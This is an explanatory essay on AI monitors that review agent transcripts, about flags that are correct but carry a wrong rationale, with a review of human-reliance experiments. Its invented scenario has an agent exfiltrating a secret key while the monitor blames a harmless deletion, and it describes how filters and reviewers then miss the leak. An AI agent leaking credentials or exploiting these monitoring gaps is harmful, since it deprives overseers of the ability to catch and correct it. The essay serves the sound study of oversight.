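# When an AI monitor flags correctly for the wrong reason: effects on human review, and how to score attribution

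## How a correct flag can carry a wrong reason

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next step, sometimes for hours. Companies that run agents on their own code and research use other AI models, called monitors, to read the record of each run and flag the runs that people should examine. A monitor usually gives a reason for its flag. The reason may be a sentence or two, a quoted passage or a step number.

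A monitor can correctly flag a run in which the agent did something harmful, but blame a harmless step or name the wrong fault. Detection is telling bad runs from harmless ones, and attribution is naming what makes a run bad. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), attribution requires the monitor to pick out a single step. Not all tests of monitors cover both tasks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, covers only detection, to keep its labels unambiguous.

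Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for years how explanations affect people who take advice from AI. Almost none of these studies used agent transcripts, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as reading X-rays or spotting fake reviews.

### From transcript to response

In an invented example, a software company asks an agent to move its build scripts to a new machine, which takes the agent 50 steps. At step 12, the agent deletes a folder of temporary files that it created a few steps earlier, which is harmless. At step 31, it copies a configuration file containing a secret key to the company's cloud storage onto an outside server. The other steps are ordinary. A monitor flags the run and gives as its reason that the agent deleted files at step 12 without permission.

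The monitor reads the transcript, the ordered record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, and gives it a score, say 85 out of 100. The company sets a threshold, and a score above it becomes a flag. The monitor also writes a reason for the flag, called the rationale, but nothing guarantees that the rationale describes what raised the score.

Much of this monitoring happens offline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that the monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted and do not intercept anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending such monitoring to most of the company's internal agent use. In the invented case, the key is therefore already on the outside server when the monitor raises the flag, and it can be misused until somebody cancels it.

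A flag often passes through more filters before it reaches a person. AI agents may do a first-pass review, and people then read only a subset of the flagged cases, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what an evaluator could inspect at this stage: the rules for escalating a flag, the queues, the number of flagged runs that filters discard, and the logs of how staff handled past flags. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts built to contain harmful acts), but not how often those transcripts reach human review. These filters could discard a correct flag because its reason is wrong. If the filtering model checks only the step that the monitor cited, it will find a routine cleanup at step 12 and drop the flag, and no person will learn about step 31.

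A flag that survives reaches a reviewer, who decides whether the activity is concerning and what to do about it. Serious cases may go on to specialists. For example, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI has passed moderate-severity alerts to its safety oversight and security incident teams. In the invented run, the right response would be to cancel the key, search the storage logs for access by strangers, and look for the same upload in other runs.

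### What a reviewer may do with step 12

The reviewer opens step 12 and finds nothing wrong with it, so the natural response is to dismiss the flag. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists this among the general pitfalls of AI advice. When a recommendation is right but its explanation is wrong, the person may reject the correct answer. In the paper's example, an AI advisor states that a maze has a way out and draws the path. If the path runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, checking step 12 shows that the monitor's reason was wrong, but the problem may be in one of the 49 steps the reviewer hasn't read.

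A mistaken dismissal can also affect later recalibration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly advises operators to compare human verdicts with monitor decisions after deployment and to recalibrate when agents, tools or workload change. In that comparison, the dismissed flag would look like a false alarm.

A more persistent reviewer reads on and reaches step 31. The outcome is good, but the rationale has slowed the review. Fok and Weld hold that such a reviewer has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no work. That is a little too harsh when applied to a flag, because the monitor did pick this run out of a great many, and that selection remains valuable even when the reason is useless. The reviewer does lose guidance on where to look within the run.

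The reviewer may also believe the rationale. If the company lost files to an agent last month, for example, a deletion may look serious. The reviewer confirms the flag, restores the folder and bars the agent from deleting anything, but the key stays valid. Because the monitor flagged a bad run and the reviewer agreed, the case counts as a success in a tally of confirmed flags, and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

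### Four combinations of verdict and reason

An AI's verdict and its reason can each be right or wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) names the four combinations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with AI advice. The same names can be used for monitors, with some care.

| Verdict | Reason | Name | Example with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Convincing | Flags the bad run and cites the upload of the key at step 31 |
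| Right | Wrong | Confusing | Flags the bad run and cites the deletion at step 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Misleading | Flags a harmless run and accurately cites a step where the agent read a key it was allowed to read |
| Wrong | Wrong | Revealing | Flags a harmless run and cites an upload that never happened |

In the third row, a "right" reason can only mean one whose statements are accurate, because a harmless run has no harmful step to identify. Kayser and colleagues used "right" in this sense. Radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation on a seven-point scale, and the researchers split the explanations at the median. Their "wrong" explanations are therefore the less accurate half, and some of them still contain much that is true.

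A correct flag with a bad reason and a false flag with a bad reason look alike to a reviewer, but the first calls for more reading and the second for dismissal. In the X-ray material, incorrect advice generally came with less accurate explanations, so a bad explanation was evidence against the advice. If a monitor behaves the same way, a reviewer who dismisses every flag with a bad reason will usually be right, but will occasionally dismiss a correct one, such as a flag for a stolen key.

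People can judge a verdict separately from the reason for it, whether or not the question has a true answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) crossed two recommendations with two justifications for everyday moral dilemmas, so that an advisor could share a person's decision, their values, or both. The study concerns agreement with the user, not truth, but it found that people weighed decisions and values separately. The most popular choice for advice, at 40%, was an advisor that argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

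### Ways in which a reason can be wrong

In the invented case, the monitor cites the wrong step, and how much this matters depends on how far that step is from the upload. If the monitor had cited step 30, where we can suppose the agent opened the configuration file, a reviewer would be unlikely to miss the upload on the next line. Step 12, which it did cite, is far enough away that the reviewer would look in the wrong place.

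A monitor can also identify the right step but the wrong kind of fault. It might cite step 31, the upload, but report only that the agent used an unapproved network tool. A reviewer who looks at the upload has a fair chance of seeing what it contains, but one who reads only the rationale may file the case as a minor policy breach.

A monitor can identify the right step and the right violation but still misdescribe the harm. For example, it might correctly report an unauthorised upload at step 31 but warn that the file reveals the layout of the company's servers, when the danger is the key in the file. The reviewer asks the host of the outside server to delete the file and closes the case, but anyone who copied the key can still use it. This error is hard to catch because the transcript seems to support the monitor's explanation, and the reviewer has to know what the key opens to see the mistake.

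Some rationales are not specific to the case. "Agents with access to a command line can cause serious damage" is true of this run and of thousands of harmless ones, and gives the reviewer nothing to check.

Other wrong reasons contradict the verdict. A monitor might score the run at 85 and then write that the deletion at step 12 was routine cleanup within the agent's permissions. A reviewer can at least see this contradiction in the monitor's output before opening any of the run's steps. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses "imperfect XAI" (explainable AI) for techniques whose explanations may not fit the AI's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

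### Truth, faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale can be true of the run without being faithful, that is, without reporting what drove the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Truth is separate from both properties. Oana-Maria Camburu, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the answer, which does not depend on how any model decided.

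The 50-step run can supply a rationale with each property alone:

- True only: the monitor cites the leaked key at step 31, in a note so garbled that the reviewer does not believe it, although the deletion at step 12 was what raised the score.
- Faithful only: the deletion raised the score and the monitor reports as much, but the deletion was harmless and the reviewer finds the complaint weak.
- Plausible only: the monitor writes that the agent wiped its logs at step 12 to cover its tracks. The folder held no logs, and the score rose because of the odd server address at step 31.

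Fok and Weld argue that, for a decision on a single case, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person check the answer. An unfaithful rationale that points to step 31 would still serve the reviewer well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a similar rule for people who review an agent's work: an explanation counts as evidence only if it makes a check possible.

The monitor's developer cares instead about whether the complaint about step 12 is faithful. If it is, the correct flag was luck. The monitor reacts to deletions, so it will flag harmless runs that delete temporary files and miss a theft in a run that deletes nothing. If the complaint is unfaithful, the monitor may have detected the upload but described it poorly, and its detection may be sound. The reviewer sees the same sentence in both cases and cannot tell from it which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg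 had legal consequences in mind when they wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", but the worry also applies to a reviewer with a queue to clear.

### Overreliance, underreliance and two fractions

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A reviewer who dismisses the correct flag on the 50-step run underrelies on the monitor.

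These definitions leave out what the person would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and proposed two fractions:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

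RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a person sorts 100 runs into bad and harmless, then sees a monitor's verdict on each. Person and monitor are both right on 60 runs and both wrong on 10, and the person keeps those answers. On 20 runs the person was wrong and the monitor right, and the person switches to the monitor's answer on 12, so RAIR is 12/20, or 0.60. On the other 10 runs the person was right and the monitor wrong, and the person keeps the right answer on 7, so RSR is 7/10, or 0.70. The person ends with 79 correct answers, up from 70, while the monitor alone had 80.

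The amount of overreliance depends on the definition. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 3 cases where the person gave up a right answer because of the monitor. The older definition gives 13, because it also includes the 10 runs where both the person and the monitor were wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 used each approach, so overreliance figures from different experiments are often not comparable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis by lay people, uses the two fractions.

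Measured values can be far from 1. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. RAIR was about 30% when the AI gave only its advice and 39% when it also highlighted the words that had influenced that advice. RSR stayed near 70% in both cases.

Neither fraction accounts for the reason behind a flag. If a reviewer would have passed the 50-step run as clean but confirms the flag because of the deletion, the case adds one to the numerator of RAIR, even though a stranger still has the key.

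### When following the advice is enough

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice is an answer to the same question the participant was asked. Morrison and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a bird, asked for the species, and then showed them the AI's choice with an explanation. If the AI has the species right, a participant who adopts its answer is right too, however bad the explanation was. The explanation can only make the participant more or less willing to adopt that answer.

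A reviewer who sees a flag on an agent's run learns only that something in the run is bad. The reviewer still has to find out what went wrong, how far the harm reaches and what to repair, and the monitor's reason guides that work. Experiments usually count accepting a correct verdict as success. They can therefore show whether a bad reason leads reviewers to reject a correct verdict, but they can't detect when a reviewer accepts the verdict and fixes the wrong thing.

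Other differences make it hard to apply the effect sizes from these studies to transcript review. A person can see a whole bird or X-ray at once, but the reason attached to a long transcript may determine which part anyone reads. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants. A security engineer might recognize a weak complaint about deleted files sooner than a lay participant would, and might therefore close the case sooner.

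## Experiments that pair correct advice with a wrong explanation

In four experiments, researchers gave people correct AI advice with a wrong explanation and measured how often they still reached the right answer. The participants identified birds, sorted buildings by style, solved logic puzzles or read chest X-rays. None of them read an agent's transcript, but they faced the same kind of decision as a reviewer who opens step 12, finds a harmless deletion and has to decide whether the flag still has any value.

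### What counted as a wrong explanation

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people for the bird experiment, through birding and conservation groups and an online panel. For each of 12 photographs, participants named the species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and in each group three explanations were correct and three were wrong.

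About half of the participants read one-sentence explanations that listed features such as a yellow belly or a striped breast. Morrison and colleagues counted a sentence as wrong if any part of it did not match a field guide's description of the species the AI had named. One sentence, for example, wrongly listed a grey head for the Cerulean Warbler. The other participants saw three photographs of birds that a program had picked as the most similar. The photographs counted as wrong if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named. In one case the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

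Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. They chose the task because most people know little about it. Forty worked alone, 40 saw only an AI's answer, 40 saw the answer with a correct explanation, and 40 saw it with a wrong one. The AI's answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. To get wrong ones, the researchers told it to classify the building and then justify the answer misleadingly, using things that were really in the picture. A participant might therefore see an Art Nouveau building correctly labeled, with an explanation that cited features typical of Art Deco.

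In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. The students worked with an imitation of ChatGPT whose answers the researchers had written in advance. Of the 13 right answers, seven came with a sound explanation and six with one that supported the answer but missed the point of the puzzle. In one puzzle, the student had to pick the word that did not belong. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but said that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

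Kayser and colleagues used real errors from a model they had trained to read X-rays. Their 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 X-rays. For 20 of these, participants saw only the AI's finding, such as pneumonia. For the rest, the finding came with a sentence explaining it, a heat map that coloured the regions contributing most to the model's output, or both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The explanations counted as wrong are again the half that radiologists rated less accurate.

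Cabitza and colleagues distinguish explanations that do not fit the advice from explanations that fit the advice but not the case. In the bird and building experiments, most of the wrong explanations did not fit the advice, because they described or showed a different species or style. The puzzle explanations fit the advice but not the case. The complaint about step 12 is similar, because deleting files without permission would be a good reason to flag a run but was not what was wrong with this one. A monitor that flagged a run and then described only routine work would be closer to the mismatched bird photographs. The puzzle experiment therefore best resembles this monitor error, but it had the fewest participants.

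### How often people turned down the right answer

The bird experiment gives the most direct measure, because participants answered before they saw the advice. RAIR is the share of cases in which participants switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Morrison and colleagues calculate RAIR separately for correct and wrong explanations and call the difference the "Deception of Reliance".

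Among non-experts who saw photographs, RAIR was 0.26 lower when the photographs were wrong, meaning they missed about 26 more of every 100 chances to adopt a right answer. A gap this large would turn up in about one experiment in a hundred if the explanations made no difference (p = .01). Among experts who saw photographs, RAIR was 0.16 lower, with weaker evidence (p = .10). Among non-experts who read sentences, it was only 0.03 lower, which is well within what chance would produce (p = .68). For experts who read sentences, the combined score that Morrison and colleagues report implies a gap of roughly 0.06, but doesn't show whether RAIR rose or fell.

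The same paper also reports accuracy, which combines responses to right and wrong advice. Each participant saw six birds with correct explanations and six with wrong ones, and in each set the AI had named the wrong species for three of the six. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the AI's answer, so three photographs of the wrong species were a correct explanation when the AI had named that species. Experts who had first named the bird correctly kept their answer despite wrong advice in only 29% of cases when the photographs matched that advice, compared with 57% when they did not. Mismatched photographs thus led experts to reject some right advice but also protected them from some wrong advice. Accuracy over all six birds could therefore stay level even if experts had rejected a good deal of right advice.

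Less could cancel out for non-experts, because they named only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly on their own. Nearly all of their later right answers therefore probably came from right advice. Non-experts who saw photographs named about 49% of the birds correctly when the explanations were correct and 37% when they were wrong. If the whole drop occurred on the birds with right advice, which made up half of each set, accuracy on those birds would have fallen by about 25 points, which is close to the 0.26.

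The same arithmetic is less reassuring for sentences. Accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, which could mean a drop of up to 12 points on the birds with correct advice, even though RAIR changed by only 0.03. Wrong sentences may have done more harm than the change in RAIR suggests, but only 28 non-experts read sentences, so a few answers can shift the results.

Spitzer and colleagues avoided the mixing problem by making the advice right every time, so anyone who copied the AI would have scored 100%. Participants who saw correct explanations scored 92.5%, those who saw the answer alone 87.9%, and those who saw wrong explanations 86.0%. Participants without any help scored 60.8%. Each group gave 480 answers, so the group with wrong explanations made about 67 errors and the group with correct ones made 36. That difference is statistically significant (p = .021 after correction for multiple comparisons).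 Rejecting right advice is a sign of underreliance, although Spitzer and colleagues interpret it as a sign that participants relied on the AI too much.

The students solving puzzles did much worse when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a sound one. Cabitza and colleagues report a standardized effect of 0.51 (p < .001), which they class as large. They also report that an accuracy score drawn at random from the sound-explanation condition will be higher than one drawn from the misleading-explanation condition about 79% of the time.

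The sound and the misleading explanations belonged to different puzzles, so students might have done worse with misleading explanations because those puzzles were harder. Cabitza and colleagues say that those puzzles were easier, in which case the true effect would be larger than the measured one. But with only six puzzles with misleading explanations and seven with sound ones, one unusual puzzle could still change the result considerably. Swapping the explanations between two groups of students would have been a better design. Cabitza and colleagues present the work as exploratory.

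### Wrong explanations compared with none

A company that runs a monitor can try to improve the monitor's reasons, or hide them and show reviewers only the flag. To decide whether to hide them, the company needs to know how showing a wrong reason compares with showing none. The bird and puzzle experiments did not make this comparison, because every participant saw some kind of explanation.

In the building experiment, people who saw wrong explanations scored 1.9 points lower than people who saw only the answer, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .293). Most of the 6.5-point gap between correct and wrong explanations therefore came from correct explanations helping people. This suggests that a reviewer given a wrong reason may not be much worse off than one given no reason. But with 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest harm, so it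 does not show that wrong explanations are safe.

This result may not fully apply to monitors, because participants in that group saw 12 wrong explanations and no correct ones. A monitor will give a mix of correct and wrong reasons, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge of deployed AI in general, and a reviewer who has found the last ten reasons useful may treat the eleventh differently.

Kayser and colleagues mixed good and bad explanations, and showed each X-ray to some participants without an explanation. This removes the problem with the puzzles, since each X-ray is equally hard in every condition. The model's errors were also natural. In one of the paper's examples, the AI correctly found aspiration (material breathed into the lungs), but the explanations had low ratings, and participants who saw them were less accurate than those who saw only the finding.

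The general comparison with no explanation, though, pools correct advice that has a poor explanation with wrong advice that has a good one. Across both, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points relative to no explanation (p < .05), and heat maps with sentences lowered it by 3.9 points (p = .06). Sentences alone showed no such drop. These figures don't isolate the effect of giving a wrong reason for a right verdict, because part of the drop comes from people who followed wrong advice because its explanation was good. Some of the paper's results were also no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

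| Experiment | Wrong explanation compared with a correct one | Wrong explanation compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (Morrison and colleagues) | With photographs, RAIR lower by 0.26 for non-experts and 0.16 for experts; with sentences, lower by 0.03 for non-experts | No such group |
| Buildings (Spitzer and colleagues) | Accuracy 6.5 points lower | Accuracy 1.9 points lower, not significant |
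| Puzzles (Cabitza and colleagues) | Accuracy much lower, but on different puzzles | No such group |
| X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | With correct advice, accuracy rose with the quality of the explanation, less so for sentences | 4.9 points lower for heat maps, 3.9 for both formats, no drop for sentences; these figures include good explanations of wrong advice |

There are fewer experiments on this question than papers. Spitzer's *Imperfections of XAI* reports 136 participants, apparently the same people who identified birds for Morrison and colleagues, so it is not an independent replication. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the building study, describes the same design with 160 participants.

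A person's willingness to reject advice because of a bad reason probably also depends on how often earlier advice was right. The AI was right about half of the birds, 13 of the 19 puzzles, 70% of the X-rays and all of the buildings. No experiment varied this share while holding the rest constant. If most of a monitor's flags are false alarms, reviewers may dismiss correct but badly explained flags more often than participants in any of these experiments dismissed correct advice.

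### Sentences and pictures

In two of the experiments, wrong sentences turned people away from correct advice less than wrong pictures did. Non-experts' RAIR fell by 0.03 with wrong sentences about birds and by 0.26 with wrong photographs. In Kayser and colleagues' "confusing" cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with a sentence than with a heat map, and 5.7 points more accurate with the sentence alone than with both.

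One likely cause is that people notice a wrong picture more easily than a wrong sentence. In about 90% of the bird cases with right advice and wrong photographs, the three photographs did not match each other, so people could see that they were poor support for one answer without knowing anything about warblers. A sentence that gives the bird a grey head instead of a blue one looks as coherent as a correct sentence. Morrison and colleagues add that their sentences were so short and general that many would have fitted several species.

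The two formats were also wrong to different degrees. A sentence counted as wrong if it had one false detail, but a set of three photographs counted as wrong only if at least two showed the wrong species. Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing the formats directly, because they carry different information and fail in different ways. Their results show that a glaring mismatch led people to reject correct advice and a subtle one mostly did not, but they do not establish that text itself is safer.

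The X-ray study points to another cause, which is that participants agreed with the AI more often when it supplied a sentence (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). This extra agreement was harmful when the advice was wrong. In those cases, people who read sentences were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. When the advice was wrong but the sentence had a fairly high rating, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Careful reading therefore probably contributed little to the better result for sentences in the confusing case, where people accepted more of the AI's advice and that advice happened to be right.

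In a survey after the task, participants also ranked sentences as their favorite format. On average, they judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with sentences, although both had exactly the same accuracy.

When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both a sentence and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only the sentence, presumably because a doctor could check one against the other. Roughly the same check is possible in monitoring when a rationale combines a written complaint with a step number or a quoted passage. If the complaint says that the agent leaked a key but the cited step shows a deleted folder, the reviewer can see at once that something is wrong. The reviewer may then search the rest of the run or close the case, and on the X-rays a visible mismatch did not help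 when the advice was right. Studies of misplaced marks on medical images examine this more closely.

In the other two experiments, which used buildings and puzzles, people did worse with wrong written explanations than with correct ones, so wrong text is not always harmless. People in both experiments could also check what they read. Participants in the building study could open a short description of each style at any time during the task, and a student solving the puzzles could see that a list of flower names is not a list of colours. This fits the idea that people drop right advice when they notice that the reason is bad, whatever the format of the explanation. That remains a plausible reading, because the experiments were not designed to test it and their formats, tasks and participants all differed.

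Morrison and colleagues worded some explanations assertively ("definitely", "clearly"), some cautiously ("might be", "appears to be") and some neutrally. The tone made no measurable difference to how often people took right advice or resisted wrong advice, though many participants said they would like the wording to match the AI's confidence. A monitor's developer should probably not expect much protection from adding "possibly" to a wrong reason.

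In the X-ray study, the quality of the explanation also had no significant effect on how long the doctors took. They spent 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a sentence and 43.1 with both. A bad reason could delay a reviewer far more in a long transcript, where the reviewer has to read on to find the fault.

### What people believed afterwards

We cannot tell from accuracy whether a reviewer who confirms a correct flag has understood what went wrong. Spitzer and colleagues collected more direct evidence of understanding. After the main task, they took the AI away, gave participants six more buildings to sort, and then asked them to describe each of the three styles in their own words.

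The paper's tests only partly support the "misinformation effect" described in its abstract, in which wrong explanations lead people to flawed reasoning and impair their ability to do the task afterwards. On the six new buildings, people scored 72.5% if they had seen correct explanations, 65.4% if they had seen only answers, 63.3% if they had seen wrong explanations, and 51.3% if they had never had help. The difference between correct and wrong explanations had a corrected p-value of .085, which Spitzer and colleagues call significant because they set their threshold at .10 instead of the usual .05. Scores after wrong explanations and after answers alone did not differ significantly (p = .356). The result is also hard to describe as impairment, because people who had seen wrong explanations scored 12 percentage points higher than people who had worked alone throughout.

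A head start accounts for most of the 9-point gap between the groups with correct and wrong explanations. Participants had sorted six buildings before they saw any AI, and Spitzer and colleagues compared how much each group improved from that test to the last one. The group with wrong explanations improved by only 2.5 points less than the group with correct ones (p = .97), so the group with correct explanations started about 7 points ahead. The initial differences between the groups were not significant, and random assignment can produce differences of this size with 40 people per group. The head start may also explain part of the 6.5-point gap in the main task, though probably less of it, because participants in that task could copy the right answer without knowing anything.

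The written descriptions give better evidence of a lasting effect. A language model graded each description from 0 to 5 against a reference text. People who had seen wrong explanations averaged 54.6% of the maximum score, while people who had seen only the AI's answers averaged 62.4% (p = .046). The averages were 60.0% after correct explanations and 57.2% without any AI, and neither differed significantly from the average after wrong explanations. So wrong explanations left people with a somewhat poorer idea of the styles than answers alone did, even though they had sorted the buildings almost as accurately.

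This is the closest any of the four experiments comes to a reviewer who correctly judges a run to be bad but misunderstands why. It still differs from that case because participants described styles in general, and nobody asked them why a particular building was Georgian. A language model also assigned the grades, which Spitzer and colleagues list as a limitation. In a similar test for monitors, reviewers would be asked after each confirmed flag what the agent did wrong and what they would repair.

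Spitzer and colleagues also found that people barely adjusted their trust in the AI. On the questionnaire, it averaged 47.1% among those who had seen only wrong explanations and 48.8% among those who had seen only correct ones. Other experiments, on trust and on convincing reasons for wrong advice, test more directly when bad reasons affect people's trust.

Cabitza and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Confidence did not differ significantly between sound and misleading explanations (p = .086), and the observed effect was small. They conclude that the students did not realize the explanations were misleading. They may be right, but the students were rating their own final answers. A student who recognized a bad explanation, rejected the AI's answer and chose another option could feel just as sure. A sample of 22 people may also be too small to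 detect a real drop in confidence.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the paper's name for its main finding, the "XAI halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes people wary of the advice it comes with, so they discard the advice even when it is correct. Yet the paper also describes students as satisfied with the misleading explanations and temporarily blind to whether the advice was right. A student who was satisfied with the explanation would have accepted the answer it supported, which was correct, so the extra errors must come from students who departed from the AI's answer. Some may have distrusted it, while others may have believed the bad explanation and reasoned from it to a different option. The paper's analysis of reliance fits distrust somewhat better, because students tended to stay closer to their initial decisions after misleading explanations.

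For a monitor, the two routes call for different remedies. If reviewers reject a flag because its reason is visibly bad, it may be enough to tell them that this monitor often catches bad runs for the wrong reason, and that they should read further when the reason looks bad. That advice would not help a reviewer who believed the bad reason, because they would not know that it applied.

### Experts and beginners

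Only the bird experiment used a separate test to divide its participants into experts and non-experts. Morrison and colleagues first asked everyone to identify six other birds, and classed 83 participants as experts (average score 84%) and 53 as non-experts (39%). With photographs, the correctness of the explanation had less effect on whether experts adopted correct advice than on whether non-experts did (0.16 against 0.26; interaction p = .03).

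This may be partly because experts adopted the AI's right answers less often than non-experts did, whether the explanation was correct or wrong. Experts were also better at keeping their own right answers. With the AI's help, they correctly named 55% to 57% of the birds, compared with 50% for the AI alone and 46% to 48% for the experts alone. Non-experts improved greatly with the AI's help but never outperformed it.

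Cabitza and colleagues report that misleading explanations hurt weak students more than strong ones (p = .04). They compared the top and bottom quarters of 22 students, so each group had only five or six people. The finding is also partly circular because they ranked students by accuracy in the experiment itself, so a student who did badly because of the misleading explanations would tend to land in the bottom quarter.

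The other two experiments provide little evidence about expertise. The building study was open to people of any background and did not compare experts with beginners. Kayser and colleagues left out specialist radiologists because they wanted participants who knew enough to question the AI but would still pay attention to it. A reviewer who understands software but did not build the system the agent was working on may fit that description.

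Experience may not protect security engineers from a monitor's bad reasons. An expert birder can often identify a bird on sight without an explanation, but an engineer who knows a great deal about stolen keys still has to find which of 50 steps contains one. Experienced reviewers may also be reluctant to accept the AI's correct answers, as the expert birders were.

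## Experiments on trust and on convincing reasons for wrong advice

A reviewer who keeps opening steps like step 12 and finding nothing wrong may lose trust in the monitor and start dismissing its correct flags unread. A convincing reason can instead lead a reviewer to act on a false flag. Suppose an agent reads a secret key it is allowed to read, and the monitor flags the harmless run with a fluent rationale about how attackers steal keys. A reviewer who believes the rationale may cancel a working key, suspend the agent and spend a day investigating a theft that never happened. Researchers have studied both reactions, but in tasks involving used cars, skin photographs, news headlines and mazes rather than transcripts.

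### Trust after a bad reason

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (Papenmeier and colleagues, 2019) compared people's trust in AI systems at three levels of accuracy, each with three levels of explanation fidelity, which is close to faithfulness. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. But for a system of medium accuracy (0.76), low-fidelity explanations lowered trust, while high-fidelity explanations did not. The explanations were minimal, and Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that such explanations can damage trust but not improve it.

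They suggest that people feel deceived when they have to reconcile an explanation with their own idea of how the system works. A reviewer who thinks the monitor detects stolen secrets might feel deceived if its explanation for a flag is about temporary files.

An explanation with no content, which psychologists call placebic, may do less damage than one that seems wrong. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts that Langer and colleagues found people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences, though they noticed when there was no explanation at all. Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine an explanation carefully only when something gives them cause to. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn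 and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that even poor explanations can change what people believe and do.

By this reasoning, a reviewer might accept "Agents with access to a command line can cause serious damage" when confirming the flag has few consequences. The same reviewer would probably read it more critically if confirming the flag meant halting a product release.

Trust may also respond weakly to errors. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), researchers planted wrong advice among a series of skin images and expected participants' confidence in the AI to fall substantially. Confidence was lowest, at 53%, on the sixth image, possibly because of a wrong suggestion, but the drop after wrong advice was not statistically significant. An experiment with a few images doesn't show what happens to reviewers who see bad reasons every week for months.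 Those reviewers will also miss some errors, and if they dismiss a correct flag or confirm a false one, they may never find out and so have no reason to change how much they trust the monitor.

People's stated trust can differ from their behavior. In Spitzer and colleagues' building experiment, for example, wrong explanations led people to reject more correct advice but hardly changed their trust ratings. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that pushed people to think harder, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that asks reviewers to rate its monitor's reasons may therefore learn little about whether those reasons lead to correct decisions.

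### Good-sounding reasons for wrong advice

Much of the recent work on overreliance builds on Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of texts or answered logic questions with help from an AI that was roughly as accurate as they were. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for this kind of outcome, in which explanations meant to open an AI's "black box" fail to improve people's decisions or make them worse.

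Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a newer model. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% of the time with them (p = .007). They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .515). Explanations did not make people measurably better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points only because most of the advice was right.

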